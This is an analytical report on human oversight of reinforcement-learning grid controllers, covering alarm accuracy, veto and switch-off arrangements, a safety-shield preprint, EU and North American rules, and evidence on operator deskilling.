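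A warning system whose alerts are right one time in seven can still save a lot of work. If a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors, checking all 1,000 decisions takes 50 hours and catches eight errors. Checking only the 58 flagged decisions takes just under three hours and catches about six. The checking time per error caught falls from 375 minutes to 27.

This calculation assumes that operators check the 58th warning as carefully as the first. An operator who finds nothing wrong six times out of seven has good reason to check the next warning less carefully, and the automation-bias experiments suggest that a quick look often misses the error. The 942 decisions without a warning include two bad ones, and operators will miss both if they take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well, as operators did in Ohio in 2003.

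### How many alarms can a control room take?

Operators would receive a controller's warnings alongside all the other alarms in the control room. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms at that rate, even if they are all accurate.

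Process plants have detailed guidance on alarm load. The best-known guides are Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) and the ISA-18.2 standard, which companies use as benchmarks for their own alarm systems. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) supports using "critical alarms per operator hour" as a safety metric.

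The average rate of warnings can be low even when the peak rate is dangerous. A controller that decides every five minutes takes about three and a half days to make 1,000 decisions, so 58 warnings in that time is about 17 a day, or 0.7 an hour. But warnings triggered by overloads or unfamiliar states would tend to cluster. If 20 of the 58 came during two hours of a storm, checking them for three minutes each would take half of one operator's time while other alarms were sounding. Hills, who compared two companies' alarm records with the industry standards, found that repeated, high-frequency alarms also corrupted the data and the performance figures.

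HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that operators need time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. A message that the controller's confidence is low does not meet this requirement, because it does not tell the operator what to do. If the warning is instead that the town would lose supply if a line were lost, the operator can respond by starting the plant, provided there is still time.

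### How accurate is accurate enough?

The competition's budget of 1.5 alarms a day was a modelling choice, not a measured limit on human attention, but it gives a rough idea of the accuracy required. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If 1% of them are bad and the system flags 80% of those, correct warnings alone come to 2.3 a day, which exceeds the budget before any false alarms. Improving the warnings cannot fix this, so the controller has to make fewer bad decisions.

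If one decision in 1,000 is bad, there are about 0.23 real warnings a day. To stay within the budget, the system could wrongly flag at most 0.44% of good decisions, and only 15% of its warnings would be real. For half of them to be real, it could wrongly flag at most 0.08%, about a sixtieth of the 5% in the first example. Half is an arbitrary target, but reasonable for warnings that interrupt an operator during a storm, while 15% may be enough on a quiet day.

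A company could measure the false-alarm rate within weeks, because good decisions are plentiful. The share of bad decisions that the system catches is much harder to measure. Estimating it to within about 10 percentage points takes around 60 bad decisions, which would take seven months to collect if one decision in 1,000 is bad. Somebody would also have to find the bad decisions that produced no warning.

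A second check could make a mediocre warning usable. Suppose a contingency analysis examines each of the 58 flagged decisions before the operator sees it, confirms 95% of the real warnings and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 13 warnings would remain, 60% of them real. These figures assume that the errors of the two checks are independent, which may not be true if both use the same measurements.

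Automatic fallbacks can tolerate less accurate warnings than people can. If warnings started the town's plant automatically, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean running the plant unnecessarily for about 50 of every 1,000 steps. That would waste some money but would not distract the operator.

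## Who may overrule the controller, and what makes an override work?

If a warning automatically starts the town's plant, software has overruled the controller without an operator's decision. Operators also need ways to overrule the controller. They can approve each action before it happens, veto it within a time window, set limits in advance, or switch the controller off. People call all of these methods human oversight, but each requires different knowledge and leaves the grid in a different state.

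| Power | What the operator must know | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | What the grid would do with the action and without it | After a refusal, the grid stays as it is |
| Veto within a time window | The same, and when the window closes | The grid stays as it is, but the controller may try again |
| Set limits in advance | Which conditions the limits suit | The controller acts within them, and something else has to act beyond them |
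| Switch the controller off | What it was doing and what it left unfinished | A fallback program or the operators take over |

### When silence means yes

Requiring an operator's approval does not always make the system safer, because refusing a proposal can be the dangerous choice. Suppose the controller proposes starting the town's plant at 7:20, ahead of the 8:30 storm. If the operator refuses, each line goes on carrying 80 MW with no protection against a trip. Approval also covers only what the controller proposes, so it does not help when a badly trained controller leaves the plant off and never proposes starting it.

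Under a veto, the controller's action goes ahead after a set window unless somebody objects. Suppose an operator looks at the controller's screen at random moments, once every four minutes on average. The chance of at least one look in a window of $W$ minutes is $1-e^{-W/4}$, which is 39% for two minutes and 92% for ten. A longer window gives better protection, but it delays every good action by the full length of the window.

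Which arrangement is better when nobody looks? Let $b$ be the share of actions that are bad, $B$ the cost of carrying out a bad one, and $G$ the cost of failing to carry out a good one. Silence should count as consent only if

$$bB < (1-b)\,G.$$

If one action in 200 is bad, a veto is the better default as long as a bad action does less than 199 times as much harm as missing a good one. A small change in a generator's output would probably meet this condition, but disconnecting one of the town's two lines would not. A company could therefore use a veto for some of a controller's actions and require approval for others.

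A veto also needs a duration. A controller that decides every five minutes might propose the same action at the next step, and the operator would then have to veto it 12 times an hour. If the veto stays in force until further notice, the next shift has to know about it.

### Limits and their conditions

Capping the town's imports at 100 MW would provide most of the protection it needs. When demand is 160 MW, the plant would have to supply at least 60 MW, however badly the controller has learned.

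The limit is right only while both lines are in service. If one is out for repair and the other trips, all imports stop, and the plant would have to supply the whole 160 MW by itself. An operator who sets or inherits a limit needs to know which conditions it depends on.

The controller may also be unable to follow an instruction. For example, if the plant breaks down when demand is 160 MW, the controller can keep imports below 100 MW only by cutting off customers. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether it may do that or must call the operator.

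### After switching off

A lathe is usually safe once it stops. Stopping a grid controller stops only its decisions, while demand and the weather keep changing.

Suppose the controller orders the town's plant to start at 7:20, so that it will be ready at 8:20. At 7:40 the operator notices something odd and switches the controller off. If the plant keeps starting, the town is protected before the storm. But switching off the controller may also cancel unfinished commands, and the line loads look the same either way. If the operator discovers at 7:50 that the start was cancelled, a new start will take until 8:50.

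When the controller is switched off, the operator needs to know which commands are in progress, which settings the controller changed temporarily, which reserves its decisions depended on, and when the next decision is due. If it was switched off because of bad data, the operator also needs to know whether the control-room screens use the same data.

The fallback might be a simple written rule, an earlier version of the policy, or manual control by operators. An earlier version may have the same gap in its training, much as FirstEnergy's backup server in 2003 inherited the stalled alarm program. Manual control may need more operators than are on shift. If the controller takes 20 actions an hour during a storm and a person needs three minutes for each, the work occupies one operator full time.

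A company can test whether an override works by switching the controller off on purpose. If 29 planned switch-offs all go well, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten would fail under similar conditions. At one a week, that takes about seven months. Tests on quiet mornings give little evidence of how an override would go in a storm, so the company has to test storms in a simulator.

A good fallback also lets operators act on weaker suspicions. Let $W$ be the average hourly cost with a working controller, $X$ the cost with a faulty one, and $F$ the cost with the fallback. If $q$ is the probability that the controller is faulty, switching it off pays when

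$$q > \frac{F-W}{X-W}.$$

With $W=1$, $X=41$ and $F=3$, the operator should override the controller once they think a fault is at least 5% likely. If the fallback is poor and $F=21$, they should wait until they think a fault is 50% likely. FirstEnergy's staff faced a similar choice in 2003, when they decided against a full restart.

Google's operators could take over the cooling from DeepMind's system, and Swissgrid's operators ordered balancing energy by hand before the autopilot took over that task. Both therefore have a manual fallback, at least in principle, but public accounts do not include evidence of how well it works under pressure.

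### A safety shield, step by step

Where an operator would be too slow, engineers can build the veto into software. The safety shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, the preprint from April 2026, is an example. Applied to the town, it would work like this:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting one of the two lines.
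2. The shield applies the action to a model of the grid and calculates the flows one step ahead. The remaining line would carry 160 MW.
3. It compares the result with its limit, 98% of the line's rating, and blocks the action.
4. It sends a substitute action to the grid.

The preprint describes two ways the shield replaces an unsafe action. In one, the shield looks for the safe action that differs least from the controller's proposal. In the other, the shield substitutes inaction, and the controller can only propose disconnecting a single line or doing nothing. A controller with only those options could not start the town's plant. A shield that replaces bad actions with inaction also cannot correct a failure to act.

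The tests ran for up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours of grid time at five minutes a step. The hierarchical controller has a policy that chooses broad switching goals and a separate layer that carries them out.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line load | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-substation grid, normal conditions | RL alone | 164 | 92% | not applicable |
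| | RL with shield | 188 | 89% | not reported |
| | Random actions with shield | 102 | 96% | not reported |
| 14-substation grid, one line cut | RL alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | RL with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical RL with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | RL alone | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchy without shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
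| | Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The best evidence for the shield comes from the runs with a line cut, where the shielded controller survived roughly three times as long as the ordinary RL controller. Even so, peak load averaged 114%, although the shield was supposed to stop anything above 98%. One likely reason is that the cut itself can overload other lines before the controller acts. If no available action removes the overload, the shield has no safe action to substitute.

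Most of the improvement behind the hierarchical controller's perfect score probably came from the policy rather than the shield. The shield blocked an average of 0.25 actions per run, or about five in 20 runs. The reported results do not include the hierarchical controller without its shield after a line cut, which would have shown how much the shield contributed.

On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the plain RL controller that the preprint calls insufficient. The preprint also describes that grid inconsistently, so its figures are best treated as approximate.

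A shield that often blocks actions may create work for the operators. In the runs with a line cut, the shield blocked one of the ordinary controller's actions about every 33 minutes. If each block raised an alert, operators would get about 43 alerts a day.

Looking one step ahead also misses mistakes whose effects take longer to appear. Leaving the town's plant off at 7:30 causes no overload at 7:35, and the storm is still 12 steps away. The preprint proposes longer simulations as future work.

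Adding N-1 security would close a larger gap but take more computing time. On a grid with 186 lines, the shield would have to calculate one case with everything in service and 186 cases with one line missing. At a tenth of a second each, that takes about 19 seconds per proposed action. The shield could then test about 16 actions in five minutes, which is enough to check a proposal but not to search hundreds of substitutes. More computers would speed up the calculations, but they would not correct a wrong grid model or catch voltage problems that the shield does not calculate.

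An operator may have good reason to overrule the shield. European rules let a line exceed its normal rating briefly if a remedy is ready, and a switching sequence may have to pass through such an overload to reach a safer position. A fixed 98% limit would block that sequence. One sensible arrangement would let the operators on shift relax a limit for a stated time, after which it would return automatically. Only engineers could make permanent changes.

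### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The assigned overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

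Halting a grid controller's software is easy, so Article 14's provision for stopping in a "safe state" protects the grid only if regulators read it as requiring a working fallback. The article does not specify how much time an overseer must have, but its general requirement of effective oversight would be hard to meet for an action that is over in seconds.

Under the same article, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. That requirement is weak, given that people in the life-support experiments followed wrong advice despite a warning. A provider might comply by adding a page to the manual, without ever running a simulator exercise that contains wrong advice.

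Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, rewrote the definition of a safety component but did not change Article 14. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

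If a bad redispatch decision by the town's controller could black out a hospital, a supplier should not be able to keep the controller out of the high-risk category just by describing it as a tool for saving money, even if its reward measures little else.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, makes the boundary less clear. It lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It lists a system that detects anomalies so that an operator can check them as not high-risk. A grid company would probably struggle to tell the two apart.

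The page also excludes software that warns the control room of a coming outage, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not cover missed alarms, like those at FirstEnergy in 2003.

Another excluded example is a system that forecasts imbalances in 15-minute intervals under human supervision. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but finds no direct link to harm. The example resembles the forecasting half of Swissgrid's autopilot, although Switzerland is outside the EU. None of the electricity examples describes software that acts on its forecast and dispatches power by itself.

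A company might also argue that its controller is not a safety component because a separate shield handles safety. The draft gives this argument some support by excluding a demand forecast because other systems handle the core safety functions. In the town's case, the argument would be wrong if the shield did not check for the loss of a line.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the draft guidelines also treat software as high-risk only if its user is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may be updated. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance firm, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

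The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. A system in service before then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A controller installed in November 2027 could therefore run for years outside these rules. Companies and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a policy changes its design.

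The amendment also softened a general duty on staff knowledge. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What North American rules require

In North America, people who run the transmission system in real time must hold a certificate, which they earn by examination and keep through further training. This requirement comes from NERC's reliability standards, which became mandatory after the 2003 blackout. The standards also require grid companies to act to keep their areas reliable, either directly or by instructing others. A power plant or neighbouring company must follow such an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

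Other provisions address failures seen in 2003. Companies must have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm system stops working. Operators must have the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring and control equipment, so the computer department cannot take a tool offline on its own. The same principle would stop engineers from replacing a learned controller's policy in the middle of a shift without the operators' consent.

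These rules were written for commands given by people. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so on a plain reading, a command that a controller sends by itself does not qualify. If the operators of the town's plant objected to such a command, it would be unclear whether they had to obey it. NERC has published papers on AI in real-time operations, but they are only advisory.

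### Protecting the person who acts

Formal authority is of little use to operators who expect to be punished for using it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the 2003 blackout, recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. Its *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) describes what came of that recommendation.

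Some US state regulators said informally that protection against lawsuits was adequate. The federal regulator, FERC, offered to consider limits on liability case by case, and Canadian authorities reported that their existing laws were sufficient. NERC's new standards gave directions on when to cut demand, and operators who followed approved guidelines were presumed to be protected.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that no further action was needed, but said a NERC standard should address the matter if the protection was meant to cover every operator. It also warned that retaliation can be a "powerful disincentive" to timely action. But every measure it listed concerns liability, and none would stop a company from demoting an operator who cut power to a city when it later proved unnecessary.

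Judging by hindsight would be just as unfair to an operator who overrules a learned controller. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the storm trips one of the town's lines. Starting the plant is correct because N-1 security requires it. On 98% of such mornings no line trips, and the only entry in the company's accounts is the cost of fuel. A manager who judged overrides by their outcomes would criticise 49 out of 50 correct decisions. The company has to judge them by what the operator knew at the time, which it can do only if somebody recorded it.

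### Blame without control

Some critics think that formal oversight can make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having little control over the technology. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light showed the command sent to a valve and not the valve's position, so operators believed it was closed while it was open.

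*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes flawed software look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line workers. Green would require an institution to show that using the algorithm is justified and that the proposed oversight works before adopting either.

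The criticism fits much of the evidence from control rooms. An operator with 20 seconds to stop a collapse does not control it, even if that is formally their job. In the life-support experiment, anyone relying on a log of clicks would have blamed 11 people who had completed their checks but were misled by the aid.

Removing the operator's formal role would not help, because somebody still has to act when the controller fails. A grid company can build in much of what Elish and Green find missing. It can let the operators on shift spend money on precautions without asking a manager, forbid the controller to take actions that leave too little time for a veto, and record what the operator saw.

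Such measures address Elish's concern better than Green's. They make blame fairer, because an investigator could tell whether an operator had the information, time and authority to correct an error. If any of these was missing, responsibility would lie with whoever designed the arrangement. But the measures do not prove that operators with all three catch enough errors, and Green wants evidence of that in advance. No published trial has provided such evidence for a learned grid controller.

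### What a record has to contain

In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026), two engineers at the French grid company RTE, propose one way to build such controls into software. They connect a large language model to RTE's grid simulator so that it can carry out studies an engineer requests in ordinary language. The software would offer different tools to different users. Staff who operate the grid, for instance, would not get the tools that planners use to change its structure. An expert would have to approve critical actions.

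The software can also export a study as a separate program so that a colleague could rerun it. In early tests, it completed an N-1 analysis in several steps, including on grids of realistic size. It is for studies and does not control the live grid. Picault and Goubet have not yet tested it systematically with users.

Their design also shows why record-keeping can be difficult. A simulation can produce more results than the language model can process, so the server first filters out less important limit violations. To reconstruct what the model received, an investigator would need the filtered version as well as the full results.

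For a learned controller, a useful record of one decision would include:

- the readings as the controller received them, with their times
- the version of the policy and the limits then in force
- the proposed action, the shield's verdict and the command finally sent
- what the operator's screen displayed, how long the operator had, and what the operator did

A policy that samples its actions from probabilities can choose different actions in the same state. The record therefore also needs the random number used to make the choice, because rerunning the policy without it may produce a different action.

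Observations take little storage. The simulated grid in Lehna and colleagues' study has 118 substations and 4,295 readings per observation. At eight bytes per reading and one observation every five minutes, a year of observations takes up about 3.6 gigabytes. Keeping old versions of the policy, the grid model and the operator's display in working order is harder.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be long enough to investigate a single incident, but it is too short to compare one winter's decisions with those of the winter before.

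*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said in October that most power companies would be unable to retrace which data an AI system had used, how it had acted on them and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. The article is mainly about demand forecasting and maintenance planning, and it reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

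New York may soon have better evidence of how its utilities use and govern AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The order opens an inquiry, not the audit described in the headline. An inventory alone would not show whether anyone can reconstruct a decision.

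The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Learning is not part of the definition, so it could include conventional optimisers and perhaps even contingency analysis. That would make the lists long, but it would also stop a company from leaving out a controller by calling it an optimiser. Most of the examples in Utility Dive's account, such as predicting outages and using drone images to manage vegetation, have little to do with dispatch.

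The commission could learn more by choosing one past decision at each company and asking for the inputs, the software version, the options considered and the name of the person who could have stopped the decision. If a company cannot provide this information for a maintenance forecast, it probably cannot provide it for a controller that acts every five minutes.

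## What happens to operators' skill when the controller does the work?

An operator may have the authority to take over from a controller but lack the skill to do its work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that successful automation makes this likely. Engineers who distrust human operators automate every task they know how to specify. They leave the operator to do the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest, and to take over when the automation fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day but has had less practice, because the machine has been doing the routine work.

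Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, also warned that the problem might take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors would lack that experience. A plant could therefore have a good record for years and then become less safe without any change to its software.

### From 750 events to 15

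Suppose a grid operator works 150 shifts a year and deals with five congestion events per shift, or 750 a year. If a controller takes over and hands back one event in 50, the operator deals with 15 a year, or one every ten shifts. These are the unusual ones, because the controller hands back only the events it can't solve.

The operator would have faced those 15 events anyway, so the lost practice is on the other 735. Those easy events probably help prepare an operator for hard ones, since they show how power shifts when a line is switched and which plants start on time, though the three-hundredth identical overload presumably teaches very little. The problem is bigger for new recruits, who at 15 events a year would need 50 years to face as many as an older colleague used to face in one.

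Even a small loss of skill can cancel the controller's benefit if the hard events are the expensive ones. Suppose the operator used to get 1% of the easy events and 10% of the hard ones wrong, and a mistake in a hard event costs 20 times as much. With an easy mistake as the unit of cost, the yearly total was

$$735 \times 0.01 + 15 \times 0.10 \times 20 \approx 37.$$

If the controller gets only 0.1% of the easy events wrong, and the operator now gets a share $f$ of the hard ones wrong, the total becomes

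$$735 \times 0.001 + 15 \times f \times 20 \approx 0.7 + 300f.$$

The controller stops being worthwhile once $f$ passes about 12%, barely above the original 10%. If all mistakes cost the same, it would stay worthwhile until $f$ passed 54%. A company that only counts mistakes could therefore record far fewer of them while its expected losses rise.

### Three things an operator can lose

One skill operators can lose is manual control. Bainbridge describes how an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Without practice, the expert starts to act like the beginner, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Grid operators need little of this skill because they mostly act through individual commands and telephone calls. Balancing supply and demand by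 hand is a partial exception, since an operator who is out of practice might order too much energy and then too little.

Diagnosis depends on long-term knowledge of how the system behaves. According to Bainbridge, people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily when they use it often. A grid operator needs it after almost every handover, because the controller has usually stopped at a problem it could not solve.

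Operators' knowledge of the system's current state can fade within hours, and no training course can restore it. An operator in control keeps in mind predictions and half-made plans, such as which line will be near its limit this evening and what to do about it. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture.

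Suppose the controller for the town on two lines hands back control at 7:20 on the morning of the storm, and the latest safe moment to start the plant is 7:30. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call this moment the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. An operator who needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the grid won't be ready until 7:35, which is too late however skilled they are. The controller has to hand over earlier, or the operator has to follow the situation beforehand.

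### What airline pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed some of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handled navigation.

The 16 pilots' hand flying held up fairly well, although only two of them ever practised after turning off both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot how to steer. They missed 15% of the assigned speeds on arrival without either system and 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse when they had to think about where the aircraft was and whether its instruments were right.

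| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon without the navigation computer | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold course with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |

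Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation exercise without an error. When their altimeter failed, all of them said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003, when they heard reports of trouble but did not test their alarms, which had stayed silent.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they set it and stop paying attention. The correlation fits this explanation, but pilots who were worse at navigating may also have found it harder to concentrate.

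The experiment did not measure skill loss directly, because it had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some of the errors may have had nothing to do with disuse. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and the pilots could not rely on a real copilot's advice. Casner and colleagues cite as support a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and others, who trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. Those pilots kept most of their hand-flying skills but got considerably worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of a flight.

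If the same pattern holds in control rooms, it would be bad for power grids, because a grid operator's work consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that got worse.

### What endoscopists missed

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI software in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on for some days and off for others.

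The 19 endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without it afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than the software may have caused this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations they did, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought the extra workload might be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, and that differences between the two groups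 of patients probably remained after statistical adjustment.

In the later period, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Trials generally show that such software helps, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some trials exaggerated the software's benefit because using it had made the endoscopists worse at working without it. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

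A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

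| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did few examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers accounted for who did each examination, the inexperienced group performed about as well at the end as at the start. A moderate loss remains possible for the experienced group, because the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%.

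Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may disappear once people work alone again. A control room would be more like the Polish study, because operators would take over from a controller they use every day. They would also take over without warning, whereas the Polish endoscopists could see from the start that the software was off.

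*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. Skill loss from AI is plausible, but its size is unknown even in medicine. The Polish result also may not apply to control rooms, because spotting a growth on a video is quite different from working out why several power lines are overloaded.

### What grid operators expect

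A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that measured skill loss among grid, nuclear or process operators after automation took over their work. The life-support experiments described earlier are the closest evidence, but they tested students over a few hours, and the students diagnosed faults no worse afterwards.

*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) examines what people in the field expect, using interviews with 18 specialists from grid, hydroelectric and nuclear control rooms, half of whom had worked as operators, and questionnaires from 15 Nordic grid operators.

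The operators' work has recently become more active because wind and solar power make the grid less predictable. Electricity trading is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute periods, and one operator wrote that people cannot repeat every manual task four times an hour. Nine of the 15 were optimistic about more automation, and 12 expected it to make their work more efficient. Nine were dissatisfied with their current tools, and one complained that new tools often arrive with bugs that take too long to fix.

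Several operators expected to become more passive. One described the future job as "to take over when it fails to deliver", and said this would require more training for rare events. Another asked whether they would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to work without automation. A third thought operators would mainly learn to fix bugs and understand algorithms, and doubted that they wanted to.

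One interviewee from a grid company pointed out that operators now get much of their training from the work itself. If a computer makes the decisions, the company has to provide that training separately. The budget for a controller could easily omit this cost, because no department currently pays for it.

These are expectations from a small group, and Svensson could not determine how many operators had received the questionnaire. They show that the people involved foresee the problem, but they do not show how quickly skill would fade.

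### Simulator training

In North America, NERC's *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training* requires grid companies to train their operators systematically. Bose, Podmore and Spanel quote a further requirement that companies use a simulator or similar technology for emergency training if they control equipment subject to operating limits set to prevent widespread outages.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the current standard in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). The standard extended the training rules to some support staff and some employees of power plants and line owners. An earlier version, which the commission approved in 2010, already required companies to verify that each operator could perform their tasks.

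The simulator requirement concerns emergencies, but the wording that Bose and colleagues quote does not require an exercise in which a controller fails. A company could comply by simulating storms in which the controller works perfectly. An obvious addition would be an exercise in which operators take over from the controller halfway through a storm.

Most of the evidence on how often operators would have to repeat the training comes from doctors who learned rare procedures on simulators. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* found that performance was 15% lower after six months and back at the level of untrained doctors after four years. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, a study of heart ultrasound, proficiency fell by more than 30% in six months without practice. But *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed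 procedures* cites studies in which people kept their skills for 14 months, and concludes that there is no consensus. A review from March 2026, *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, found that few studies had set out to measure skill loss.

Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, argue that the right frequency and intensity of refresher training depend on how competent the person still is. A company would therefore do better to test its operators regularly than to take a training interval from the medical literature.

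The content of training matters as well. In the experiment with pilots, those who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies and using events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. Operators can then practise diagnosing unfamiliar faults, even though trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has imagined.

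Four simulator days a year, with eight events each, would add 32 events to the 15 real ones the operator still handles. This training would take up 2.7% of the operator's 150 shifts. A company with 30 operators would need 120 extra shifts, which is most of one more operator's working year, as well as the simulator and instructors. A large grid company can afford this, but the training would replace only a small part of the 735 lost events.

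### Running the grid by hand on purpose

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators may be glad to do so. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

In the example of 750 events, if operators worked without the controller on one shift in ten, they would handle about 73 more easy events a year. At the earlier error rates, they would make about 0.7 more mistakes on easy events. Since each percentage point on the failure rate for hard events adds 3 units of loss, manual shifts would offset the extra mistakes if they lowered that rate by just over 0.2 points. Even if out-of-practice operators got 3% of the easy events wrong, a reduction of about 0.7 points would be enough.

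The calculation favours manual shifts only if handling easy events helps operators handle hard ones, which nobody has tested in a control room. Recent hand-flying practice made no significant difference to how well the pilots flew by hand. But manual work keeps operators' knowledge of the current grid up to date, which simulator training cannot do.

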